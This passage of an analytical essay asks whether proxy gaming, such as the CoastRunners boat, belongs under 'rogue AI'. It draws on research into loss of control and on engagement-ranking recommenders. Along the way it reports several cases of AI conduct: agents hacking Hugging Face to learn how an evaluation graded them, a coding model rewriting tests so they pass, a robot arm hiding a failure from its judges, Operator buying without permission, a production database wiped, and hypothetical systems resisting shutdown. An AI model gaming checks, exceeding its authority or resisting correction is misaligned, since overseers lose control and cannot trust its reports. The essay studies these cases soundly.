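The argument from the boat and ChatGPT uses a minimal notion of a goal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, under which a system has whatever goals help people predict, understand or control what it does. A chess program has the goal of capturing the opponent's queen if thinking of it that way helps you anticipate its moves. Attributing a goal to a system usually helps when the system heads for the same state from many situations and returns to it after a disturbance.

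Attributing to the boat's policy the goal of scoring points correctly predicts that the boat will circle in the lagoon instead of racing. It also predicts that the boat will go back to circling after a collision, which fits its high score despite the crashes. But the goal of knocking over those three particular targets would predict the same things, and so would a habit of steering in a circle at that spot. To choose between these descriptions, you would have to move the targets. If the boat went looking for them, it would help to think of it as seeking points or targets. If it kept circling in empty water, the habit would be the better description. Clark and Amodei's post reports no such trial.

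Even a clear result would not settle much, because Dennett's notion of a goal is so easy to satisfy. By that standard, the health-cost algorithm has a goal, since people can predict its output by treating it as trying to forecast bills, and a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees. If having a goal takes so little, nearly every system that games a proxy is pursuing one. The objection to the broad definition then fails, but the words "pursue goals" in that definition exclude almost nothing.

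Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a more demanding test in *Discovering Agents* (2022). They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A falling stone is not an agent, because it would fall the same way whatever effect its fall had.

It matters whether one applies this test to the boat's training or to the resulting policy. The training process passes, because it adapts to what the boat's actions achieve. If OpenAI had changed the game so that the targets in the lagoon gave no points, and had then trained a program from scratch, circling would have earned nothing. Training would have strengthened some other behaviour and produced a different policy.

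Suppose OpenAI finishes training the policy and then makes the targets worthless without changing how they look. Unless the policy has learned to respond to the score, its relevant observations stay the same, so it keeps the boat circling. By this test the trained policy on its own is not an agent, because the adaptation happened only during training.

The health-cost algorithm fails Kenton's test at both stages. Its training took no account of what happened to patients after the algorithm scored them, so the algorithm would have been the same even if its scores had affected them differently. Kenton's test therefore separates two cases that Dennett's notion treats alike, and it explains why "loophole" seems a more natural word in the boat's case.

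A fixed rule can pass the test if it is flexible enough. A program trained on many versions of the game might have learned to try one spot, notice that no points were coming, and move on. It would then respond to a change in the effects of its actions without further training. AI agents built on language models can do something similar by trying another way to finish a task when a command fails. The boat's policy learned a single game under a single scoring rule, so its training did not require that kind of flexibility.

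Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) raises a different doubt, about the common assumption that a system trained on reward comes to want reward. The training procedure uses the points to adjust the policy, but the policy need not represent them, as long as it contains some computation that leads to high-scoring actions. If an engineer disconnected the score counter after training, the boat would probably circle as before.

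If Turner is right, it is misleading to compare the boat to a pupil who cheats in an exam. The pupil wants the mark and knows that cheating can get it. The boat's policy may contain only a tendency to turn when the targets are in a certain position.

Turner's point also weakens the continuity argument's assumption that a system trained on a wrong objective will pursue that objective. A system might learn a better goal than the one its reward describes, a worse one, or nothing that could properly be called a goal. It is therefore hard to predict from a faulty reward what a system will do in new circumstances, and even a flawless reward would not guarantee a good goal. But Turner's argument shows only that a rewarded policy need not aim at reward. A system capable of understanding its own training might learn to aim at it, and Bengio's worry about wireheading concerns a system that has learned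 to do so.

### Subgoals as a source of autonomy

None of these accounts makes the boat autonomous, because a system can have a goal without having set it. Bengio's definition of an autonomous entity narrows this difference by also counting the subgoals a system forms while working out how to do what people asked. A system can therefore meet the definition without rejecting its instructions or inventing its own purpose.

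This gives supporters of the survey a good reply. When a system that can plan pursues a bad measure, its planning supplies the autonomy that the objection said was missing. Bengio imagines people asking an AI to fix climate change. The instructions are unclear about what counts as harm, and people are the main obstacle, so the AI designs a virus that wipes out much of humanity. This is proxy gaming, because the AI follows its instruction but defeats the purpose behind it. It is also autonomous behaviour by Bengio's definition, because nobody asked for a virus.

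In another of Bengio's examples, a military AI is tasked with destroying an enemy's computer infrastructure. It works out that it needs more experience and data to do this well, and it comes to treat the enemy's people as obstacles. Bengio adds that understanding and controlling one's surroundings helps with many goals, so systems with different objectives might all adopt it as a subgoal. He thinks the most dangerous case would be an entity he calls fully autonomous, whose main goal was to survive and reproduce.

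The reply works for systems that choose their own means to an end, but not for the health-cost algorithm, which turned insurance claims into a score and had no choice of means. The boat is a borderline case, because a fixed steering rule could have taken it to the lagoon without representing the lagoon as a place to reach.

An agent that receives a task in words, writes a plan and carries it out with software tools clearly fits Bengio's definition. In 2023 he thought language models had little or no agency, but he pointed to Auto-GPT, a program that runs a language model repeatedly to pursue a goal, as proof that people could give them more. Developers have since built many agents of this kind. The reply therefore covers far more of the systems in use than it did then, and the objection gets weaker as agents replace simple predictors.

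But in the climate example, the unclear instruction is dangerous because the system can plan and has the power to make a virus. Given the same instruction, a system that could only write text for a careful reader might have produced a useless report. Bengio claims that a superintelligent system that is autonomous and goal-directed would be potentially rogue if its goals did not strictly include the well-being of humanity and the biosphere. A bad proxy might explain why the goals left out that well-being, but not why the system was superintelligent or autonomous. Bengio also argues that a large difference in power between AI and people could amplify a slight misalignment, so much of the danger would again come from the difference in power.

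An autonomous system can also remain under human control. Suppose an agent picks its own route to a goal, but engineers watch every step and can stop it whenever they like. The agent meets Bengio's definition of autonomy, but it isn't rogue in the strict sense because humans still control it. So the reply shows that a system with a human-set objective can be autonomous, but not that proxy gaming is enough to make an autonomous system rogue.

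### What a wider category costs

The autonomy objection holds for only some of the systems that game proxies. A category that includes all of them has a drawback, which the political scientist Giovanni Sartori described in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970). The more cases a general term covers, the fewer attributes those cases usually have in common. "Animal" covers more creatures than "dog", but calling a creature an animal gives less information about it.

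Sartori used the term "conceptual stretching" for applying a familiar term to unfamiliar cases without adjusting its definition, which makes the term vague. He accepted making a concept more abstract to cover new cases, as long as scholars dropped the attributes those cases lack and admitted that the concept now means less.

If gaming a measure were enough to put something in the same class as the boat, the class would also include the Soviet nail factories and would no longer be limited to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues could fairly answer that rogue AI includes only AI by definition, but then the factories would be excluded only because they are not AI.

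Restricting the class to AI doesn't remove the problem. If you learn that a system is rogue in the strict sense, you know that it acts on its own, is outside human control and could do catastrophic harm. If the health-cost algorithm is also a rogue AI, you can infer from the label only that some AI system has worked against somebody's interests, and you would have to find out more before choosing a response. Stopping a runaway agent might require cutting off its access to computers, while fixing the health-cost algorithm required changing what it was trained to predict.

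Stretching the category to include proxy gaming could also make people too skeptical. Those who learn that the evidence for "rogue AI" includes a simulated boat circling a lagoon may conclude that the whole subject is exaggerated. They would be wrong to dismiss Bengio's argument for that reason, because it doesn't depend on the boat, but the broader category would make that mistake more likely.

### Misalignment without the word "rogue"

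In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss the same behaviour in different terms. They define misaligned AI as AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user. Nobody involved has bad intentions, and the system follows its design or instructions, but these did not match what people meant because it is hard to specify an objective completely and correctly. They separate everyday misalignment, such as toxic outputs from a chatbot, from the misalignment of advanced AI that causes catastrophic or existential harm.

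They mention the boat as one of many "amusing examples" from game agents. They associate these failures with agents that use reinforcement learning to optimise a single objective over a long time. They expect such agents to be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended real-world situations.

They base one reason on how organisations adopt technology. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations want a system to prove reliable in minor tasks before they let it make important decisions, so a system that takes commands too literally should fail long before it has much power.

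The health-cost algorithm is a difficult case for this view. Its objective was badly chosen, yet it came into wide use, partly because its evaluators relied on the same proxy. When the Society of Actuaries assessed ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted costs, a test that cannot reveal a gap between cost and need. Commercial pressure may remove robots that steal paperclips, but the algorithm's history supports the suspicion that systems with subtler failures still reach users.

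Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the algorithm did not threaten a catastrophe. They list the entrenchment of bias separately, as a systemic risk of AI, and they think such risks matter far more than catastrophic misalignment if AI is a normal technology. This position is consistent, but the algorithm also seems to fit their definition of misalignment, so their categories overlap too.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the question. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because its probability reflects an unpredictable future rather than missing measurements.

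"Speculative" here describes a kind of uncertainty, not a low probability. A 2 percent chance of an asteroid strike is alarming, and astronomers were right to keep looking. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project rejects the thesis that controlling AI systems without aligning them is enough. It also disputes the idea that people can separate out speculative risks and give them low priority. The asteroid example supports this second objection, since uncertainty that research can resolve is a good reason to do the research. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend more research to reduce uncertainty about AI's risks.

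Kapoor and Narayanan revised part of their position in September 2026, in response to a series of incidents that included hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacking the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they admit that their original essay paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test AI, before wide deployment. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

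The first admission weakens the argument from the paperclip robot. That argument relies on early tests to catch bad systems while the stakes are low, but the tests offer no protection if a system can do serious harm during them. The incident also makes it harder to maintain that agents with faulty objectives will mostly be ineffective, since an agent that can break into another company's computers is clearly effective at some tasks.

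Kapoor and Narayanan still resist treating rogue AI as a single danger. They put "rogue" in quotation marks and criticise the AI safety community for assuming that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks, and build defences against each. They see the incidents mainly as a security problem and expect further work on controlling agents to achieve more than further work on alignment. They also note that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces.

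They accept that something went wrong with control but deny that this alone makes a catastrophe likely. Their position is compatible with the autonomy objection but doesn't depend on it, since someone could agree that the agents were autonomous and still think the important questions were what the agents could attack and why nobody stopped them sooner.

### Subclasses within a broad class

The distinction between everyday and catastrophic misalignment suggests a reply to the stretching argument. Misalignment is a very wide class, but the term remains useful because people can divide it further. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) similarly analyses loss of control by degrees. A defender of the survey could likewise keep the broad definition of rogue AI and use subclasses to separate the boat from a system that threatens humanity.

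Sartori's scheme allows for this. A wide term can cover several narrower ones, each of which adds attributes. If everyone knew that "rogue AI" included both harmless and dangerous systems, calling the boat rogue would mislead nobody, and readers would look to the subclass for the details.

The name makes this harder. "Misalignment" is fairly neutral, and people readily qualify it as mild or severe, whereas "rogue" already suggests a system out of control. Using "rogue" for the whole class is like calling every tumour a cancer and then explaining that some cancers are benign. Even if the explanation is clear, it would be simpler to keep "tumour" for the wide class.

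The subclasses also have to separate the cases that people need to tell apart. The survey's four mechanisms divide systems only by how they can go wrong, so the health-cost algorithm, the boat and Bengio's virus-designing AI would all come under proxy gaming. But the algorithm only predicted costs, the boat acted in a game, and the imagined AI could plan a catastrophe. Distinguishing them would require a further division by what a system can do and how much control people still have over it.

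## The case for classifying cause and outcome separately

A third position is that proxy gaming and rogue AI don't belong in the same list, because "proxy gaming" describes how a failure arises and "rogue AI" describes what a failure becomes. Road accident statistics already separate cause from outcome, recording ice as a cause of crashes and deaths as an outcome. A crash on ice may kill no one, and fatal crashes also happen on dry roads.

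The 2023 survey's chapter on rogue AI mixes causes with outcomes. Proxy gaming and goal drift can give a system the wrong goal, while power-seeking and deception are things that a system with the wrong goal might do. Hendrycks and colleagues can fairly call all four mechanisms, since each might contribute to a catastrophe. But listing them together implies that a system gaming a proxy, such as one that steers a boat in circles in a lagoon, is as close to going rogue as one that conceals its plans.

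### Christiano's two failures

The case for classifying cause and outcome separately is strongest if the cause can occur without the outcome and the outcome without the cause. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described one scenario of each kind in *What failure looks like* (2019).

In his first scenario, people get what they can measure. Trial and error works well for persuading someone, because it is easy to check whether they changed their mind, but badly for helping them work out what is true. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens this gap. Police forces that aim to reduce complaints end up suppressing them, and companies that aim for profit manipulate their customers. For a while people notice and improve the proxies. Eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand them to systems that also pursue something easy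 to measure. Humanity gradually loses its influence over where society is going, perhaps without everyone ever agreeing that things have gone wrong.

Even if no single system escapes and millions of systems each do their assigned job, people could still lose control of the whole.

In the second scenario, training happens to produce a system that seeks influence. The system scores well because performing well is a good way to gain influence, and it behaves well while people could still recover from its failure. The reward used in training might have no fault. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce such systems. They seem likely because a wide variety of goals would lead a system to seek influence. But training changes a policy gradually, and a policy might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence effectively.

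These futures are imagined, so they show that the distinction makes sense but not that either future is likely. The cause also doesn't determine the outcome. A reader warned in a comment under the essay that systems with badly chosen proxies might also come to control armies and take power by force, which would make the first scenario much less gentle than many readers supposed.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) separates cause from outcome more generally. It argues that enough disruption would make people lose control even if no AI system gained it, and that misalignment is only one cause of loss of control.

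### Causes, paths and remedies

Some AI safety researchers have sorted published accounts of AI catastrophe into a table that separates cause from outcome. One axis gives the technical cause, which can be specification gaming, where the training data contains bad feedback, or goal misgeneralisation, where a system learns a goal that fits its training but proves wrong in new situations. The other axis gives the path to catastrophe, which is either a system seeking power in ways its designers did not intend or interactions among many systems that people depend on and can't easily stop.

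Five of the accounts combined both causes with power-seeking. The table also had gaps, because no account traced a catastrophe from goal misgeneralisation through the interaction of many systems. A single list of dangers would not have shown these gaps.

The boat's behavior can be classified by cause, since the game's score rewarded it for circling during training, but not by outcome, because the circling was not leading to anything. A table with separate columns can leave the outcome blank, whereas labeling the boat "rogue AI" implies one.

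The axis for causes separates failures less cleanly than it seems to. Feedback counts as good only if it rewards exactly what a competent and well-motivated AI would do, so one wrong rating among millions is enough for a failure to count as specification gaming, even if that rating almost certainly had no effect.

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, group risks by the remedies they call for. They work mostly at Google DeepMind, and they distinguish four areas:

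- misuse, where a user tells the system to cause harm;
- misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend;
- mistakes, where the system causes harm without realising it;
- structural risks, where harm comes from interactions between many people, organisations or systems.

Specification gaming is not one of the areas. It comes in a step earlier, as a source of misalignment.

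Two systems that game a proxy could therefore fall in different areas. Shah and colleagues consider only severe harm, but if one extends their scheme to smaller cases, the health-cost algorithm looks like a mistake, because it had no information about what its scores did to patients. An agent that fakes a test result, knowing that its developer wants a real one, is misaligned. The line isn't sharp, because they count even an "instinctive" bias picked up in training as knowing.

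The distinction matters because mistakes and misalignment need different remedies. Shah and colleagues recommend addressing mistakes through ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual deployment, and by making the system more capable. For misalignment, they recommend better oversight in training, then precautions like those a company takes against an untrustworthy employee, such as monitoring and limits on access. Making the boat's program more capable would have been a poor remedy, because the boat would probably have circled more efficiently.

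### The evidence for each link

Classifying cause and outcome separately lets researchers assess the evidence for each step between them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) does this for the argument that misaligned systems will seek power and so threaten humanity's future. Hadshar reviewed the literature, compiled a database of empirical cases and interviewed six researchers who work on the risk. She acknowledges that none of the six was a sceptic.

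She found strong evidence of specification gaming. An existing collection contained more than 70 examples from AI systems, and similar failures were common in economics, education and healthcare. Her examples include the boat and the health-cost algorithm. However, none of the cases was a catastrophe. That would require a goal that looked acceptable before deployment and proved drastically wrong afterwards.

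The evidence for goal misgeneralisation was more speculative. All the examples she found were demonstrations, often with crude differences between training and testing. In one, an agent learned to navigate mazes in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner. In testing, it went to that corner instead of to the cheese.

In 2023, power-seeking had strong theoretical support but little empirical support. Researchers had proved that, in certain formal models, most reward functions favour keeping options open. But the demonstrations came from toy environments, and language models that expressed a wish for power might only have been imitating their training text. Hadshar knew of no convincing case of a real-world AI system seeking power in this way. Researchers have since produced much more evidence on the later links, so her grades describe the evidence as of 2023.

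Her method is still useful even though those grades are out of date, because without it all the examples are grouped together as "rogue AI". Nearly all of them support the same step in the argument, so the group looks like stronger evidence than it is.

### Degrees of loss of control

Outcomes also differ in degree. Stix and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They distinguish three degrees:

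- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects all of humanity, as extinction would.

Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict. Stix and colleagues set the boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion, which is a $1 billion threshold from a 2011 American assessment of national risks, adjusted for inflation. Their strict degree of loss of control is much narrower than rogue AI in the strict sense, which requires only that an uncontrolled system could do catastrophic harm.

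They sorted the scenarios by outcome because most involved several mechanisms, often causing one another, that they could not reliably separate. They also allow for different triggers of loss of control. In a world that depended heavily on AI, a simple malfunction could cause it even if nobody had misstated a goal.

In principle, their scale has two dimensions. Severity measures how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence measures how hard it is to stop. In practice, they used the same economic estimate for both, so their graph can't show an event that is minor but very hard to stop. A small case of reward hacking in which the system successfully resisted correction would be such an event, and it would worry anyone who finds the continuity argument persuasive.

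Suppose a coding model can't fix a bug, so it rewrites the test to make its faulty code pass, and an engineer notices and undoes the change. Is this a loss of control? The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines loss of control by its outcome, as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It then lists possible sources of that risk, including misalignment, deception and power-seeking. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the definition in full.

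Read literally, the Code's definition of loss of control covers the coding model, because the engineer could not reliably direct it to fix the bug. Stix and colleagues argue against this reading because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, and a systemic risk must have a significant impact on the European market. They would classify the case as a deviation rather than loss of control.

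The *International AI Safety Report 2026* excludes present-day proxy gaming more firmly. It reserves the term "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and it discusses unintended behaviour in present-day systems under reliability. Yet its section on loss of control also explains how misalignment arises, and that explanation begins with a goal that is an imperfect proxy. The rewritten test would therefore be a reliability problem in itself and an example of a possible cause of loss of control.

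That report also lists three conditions for loss of control: a system has the capability to undermine human control, it has a propensity to use that capability, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. The coding model's cheating provides some evidence about propensity, very little about capability, and none about opportunity beyond its access to one test file.

### How a database files the boat

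The choice of category already affects public records. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists the CoastRunners boat as Incident 65. The entry names OpenAI as both the system's developer and the party harmed.

The entry has more than one classification. One taxonomy, CSETv0, has three kinds of failure: specification, where the system's behaviour did not match what the designer really wanted; robustness, where changes in the surroundings or inputs made the system unsafe; and assurance, where people could not adequately monitor or control it. It lists the boat under specification and the boat's autonomy as "unclear/unknown". A second taxonomy, applied by a machine, puts the boat under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". It lists the intent as unintentional and the timing as after deployment, although the boat was a research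 experiment.

The boat thus appears in the same database both as a faulty specification and as an AI with goals of its own. Someone who reads only the first label would fix the reward, but someone who reads only the second might look for ways to restrain the system, which would have left it just as useless for racing.

The labels also affect what a count of incidents means. Suppose a database files 100 incidents under "AI pursuing its own goals" one year and 150 the next. If 95 of the first year's cases and 145 of the second's were reward bugs, the number of other cases stayed at five. A newspaper could report a 50 percent rise in AI systems acting against human goals, when engineers had just found or reported more faulty rewards. A fall in reward bugs could also hide a rise in cases where people struggled to stop a system.

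### Four questions to ask of any case

A better record would answer several questions separately, and these sources suggest four.

Whether a proxy was gamed and whose goal was missed are separate questions. The second is necessary because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says misalignment can be a conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so a system can do exactly what its owner wants and still fail its users.

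Stix and colleagues describe an OpenAI agent, Operator, that bought something for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They also describe a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. Both systems exceeded their authority, but neither case shows that a system gamed a proxy. The playbook's remedies suit such cases well, because limiting a system's permissions works whatever caused the bad behaviour.

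*Did the system represent that its operators would object?* This is a more precise version of the condition that a misaligned system acts knowingly. The answer is yes if the system contained information indicating that its operators would not want the action, and that information influenced what it did. A rule against the action is not enough to show this, since the system might have lost track of the rule.

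When asking whether a system hid its behavior or resisted correction, it is easy to mistake an effect for a strategy. The robot arm in the 2023 survey put its hand between the camera and the ball, so its judges could not see that it had failed. But training would have rewarded that position whether or not the arm had any representation of a judge.

| Case | Proxy gamed, and whose goal missed? | Exceeded authority? | Represented an objection? | Hid or resisted? |
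|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Yes, OpenAI's | No | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Health-cost algorithm | Yes, the hospital's and its patients' | No | No sign of it | No |
| Robot arm | Yes, the researchers' | No | No sign of it | In effect only |
| Operator's purchase | Not established | Yes | Possibly, as OpenAI had trained it to ask first | Not established |

The three clear cases of proxy gaming have almost nothing in the other columns, and the case in which an agent exceeded its authority may not involve proxy gaming. Four cases chosen for illustration can't establish how often the answers coincide, but they do show that an answer to the first question can't substitute for answers to the others.

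The questions leave out how much harm a system could do. A toy agent in a sealed computer could get four bad answers and endanger nobody, so a record would also need something like the playbook's measure of severity. A system would be rogue in the strict sense if it acted autonomously, exceeded its authority, successfully resisted correction and had the power to cause a catastrophe. The answer to the first question would not change that classification, though it would matter a great deal to whoever built the next system.

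### Whether the separation hides the connection

Defenders of the survey can object that people worry about proxy gaming because it might lead to something worse. Recording the cause and the outcome on separate forms may hide that connection.

A good classification can record the connection explicitly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes each risk along seven dimensions, such as intent and whether the harm comes from people or AI, and separately maps the steps from hazard to harm. The dimensions suggest general remedies, while the map shows where a particular intervention could stop the progression to harm. Without such a map, the survey's list explains the connection less than it seems to, because it puts proxy gaming next to deception without showing how a system would get from one to the other.

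The objection does show that two categories are too few. Power-seeking is an outcome of having a wrong goal and a cause of losing control, so its classification depends on which step one is looking at. A chain with several links, like the one Hadshar graded, handles this better than a division into causes and outcomes.

Christiano describes a harder case, in which an automated law enforcement system abruptly starts seizing resources and defending itself against attempts to shut it down. Its proxy may have broken down completely, or it may never have been pursuing the proxy. He thinks there "isn't a clean line" between these possibilities. If he is right, investigators may never be able to determine the cause of some of the worst incidents. The outcome would still be clear enough, because records of the system's actions would show that it had exceeded its authority and resisted correction.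 The people trying to stop it would not need to determine its goal first.

The greater practical danger is that an engineer files a case of reward hacking as a specification bug, fixes the reward and closes the case. Stix and colleagues suggest that some deviations may be early warnings of loss of control, even though they don't count deviations as loss of control. Reward hacking can also contribute to a disaster even if the system never goes rogue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that systems finding loopholes in evaluations are now a leading concern among evaluation designers, because the loopholes make results less trustworthy. If a model games a safety test, its developer may release it without learning what it can do. A database that recorded only the faulty test score would miss this, so the record of a cause has to stay open long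 enough for someone to check its consequences.

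## Whether engagement-maximising recommenders game a proxy, and whose goal they miss

Recommender systems fit the 2023 survey's definition of rogue AI better than the boat does, and billions of people read their feeds. Hendrycks and colleagues say that recommenders designed to maximise the time people spend on platforms such as YouTube and Facebook often select enraging, exaggerated and addictive content, and that some people develop extreme or conspiratorial beliefs as a consequence. Researchers have found fairly good evidence for the claim about content and much less for the claim about beliefs. A feed that harms its users may still serve its owner's goal.

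### How a feed is ranked

When someone opens a social media app, the platform gathers candidate items, such as recent posts from accounts the person follows and posts that similar users liked. A model trained on past behaviour then predicts how the person would respond to each candidate. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that in April 2023 Twitter (now X) predicted ten types of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

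The platform combines the predictions into a score, which in a simple version is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one response, and each w is that response's weight. The platform sorts the candidates by score, highest first. Suppose a reply has a weight of 10 and a like a weight of 1. A provocative post with a 5 percent chance of a reply and a 10 percent chance of a like scores 0.6. A popular post with a 1 percent chance of a reply and a 40 percent chance of a like scores 0.5, so the provocative post goes first. People at the company choose the weights, so they decide much of what ranks highest.

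A ranker like this predicts the user's next response, and its training doesn't reward it for changing what the user will want next month. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning can have a longer horizon, with a reward such as total engagement over many visits. It can then increase its reward by showing something today that changes the user in a way that leads to more engagement later. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call rankers that consider only current desires "myopic" and describe a growing trend towards long-horizon training, including work at YouTube and Meta.

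### Two items and two goals

Suppose a ranker has to choose between two items (the numbers here are invented). Item A would hold a user's attention for 10 minutes, and the user would afterwards rate its value at 2 out of 10. Item B would hold the user's attention for 6 minutes and get a rating of 8. A ranker that maximises minutes of attention would show item A.

The ranker has failed the user. Whether it has also failed the company depends on what the company wanted. If the company wanted to offer people something they value, and chose minutes of use as a convenient measure of that, then this is proxy gaming like the boat's. But if the company sells advertising and wanted the minutes themselves, the ranker has done what the company wanted, and the user's complaint is against the company.

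The remedies differ too. OpenAI could have fixed the boat by stating its own goal more accurately, but if a company wants minutes, doing the same will make its ranker even better at choosing A. To protect users, somebody has to change what the company wants or limit what it may do, perhaps through regulation or competition.

Minutes spent on the app today can also be a bad proxy for the company's own goal. If people who see items like A every day quit the app after 100 days, the company gets 1,000 minutes from each of them. If people who see items like B every day stay for 300 days, it gets 1,800. A ranker that picks A then fails both the company and its users, and the company has a commercial reason to fix it. Milli and colleagues note that platforms do test how well their ranking algorithms retain users.

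The survey's definition of rogue AI is hard to apply here because it refers to "our interests" without specifying whose. If a system counts as rogue whenever it serves its owner but harms someone else, the term covers a great deal of software that simply follows its owner's instructions. A recommender that does what its owner asked for seems to fit better in the survey's AI race category, which covers risks caused by competition.

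### What users say they want

A study by Milli and colleagues of 806 Twitter users, recruited in February 2023, offers evidence on how often real rankers prefer items like A. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in shuffled order without seeing which feed each came from.

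The engagement-based feed contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24). Its political tweets made readers feel worse about their opponents. This supports the survey's claim about enraging content. People's choices of which accounts to follow can't alone explain the difference, because both feeds reflected those choices.

Participants also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, they slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement-based ranking to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed, by 0.18. So engagement was a tolerable proxy for users' stated wishes in general but a bad one for political tweets. The slight overall preference doesn't show that the ranking served users well, since sorting by date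 is a low standard to beat.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds that young adults had arranged to suit themselves with one that maximised engagement. The young adults' feeds overlapped with the engagement-maximising feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. The difference was greatest at the top of the ranking, where the engagement-maximising feed gave less priority to trustworthy sources than theirs did.

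A ranker that followed users' stated wishes might satisfy them and still do little for public debate. Milli and colleagues built a new feed from the ten tweets each person liked best out of the roughly twenty they had rated. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. The young adults' feeds are more encouraging, since they contained about as many opposing views as the engagement-maximising feed.

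Ratings are also a proxy for what is good for people. Someone may tick "yes" for serious journalism because it seems the right answer, but never read any. Milli and colleagues compared feeds at a single point in time, so they could not tell whether a year of better-rated tweets would have left anyone better off.

### From angry posts to extreme beliefs

The idea that recommenders make people extreme comes in large part from claims about YouTube. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) traces the dispute from 2018, when the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci proposed that YouTube promoted increasingly extreme videos to keep people watching. A newspaper investigation in 2019 followed one man's drift into the far right, and a large audit then found that recommendations could lead users towards extremist channels. Later studies found that the algorithm tended to favour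 mainstream media. They also found that most viewers of extreme channels already held strong racial or gender resentments, and arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites.

Neither viewing records nor bot studies could isolate the recommender's effect. Viewing records don't show what people would have watched without recommendations. Bots that click on whatever YouTube recommends can reveal a biased sequence of videos, but not whether a real person would have chosen a worse sequence without recommendations.

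Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to supply the missing comparison. They took the real viewing histories of 125 people from a panel of 87,988 Americans. Ninety-three of the 125 watched mainly far-right news, and the other 32 watched mainly centrist news. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that person's history. The other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations. One took the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

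On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The gap was largest for people with the most extreme viewing habits. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate news, and far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, although the homepage took longer to adjust.

This is strong evidence against the claim that recommenders push moderate viewers to the extremes, at least for YouTube after it changed its algorithm in 2019. But recommendations that people followed years earlier might have partly shaped their habits in 2021, and the method would attribute those habits to the people themselves. The experiment also used bots, so it could measure how partisan the videos were but not how they affected viewers' beliefs.

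*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on X that measured attitudes directly. A browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 American election campaign. After three days of unaltered feeds, some participants saw fewer posts expressing hostility to opponents or to democratic norms for a week, and others saw more. Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, seeing fewer such posts raised participants' ratings of the other party by 2.11 degrees on a 100-degree scale of warmth, and seeing more lowered them by 2.48.

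So the order of posts can affect how people feel about each other, though the effect over a week was small. The experiment doesn't show that maximising engagement has this effect, because the researchers did the reordering. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An engagement-based ranker might therefore spread hostility mainly by favouring political posts.

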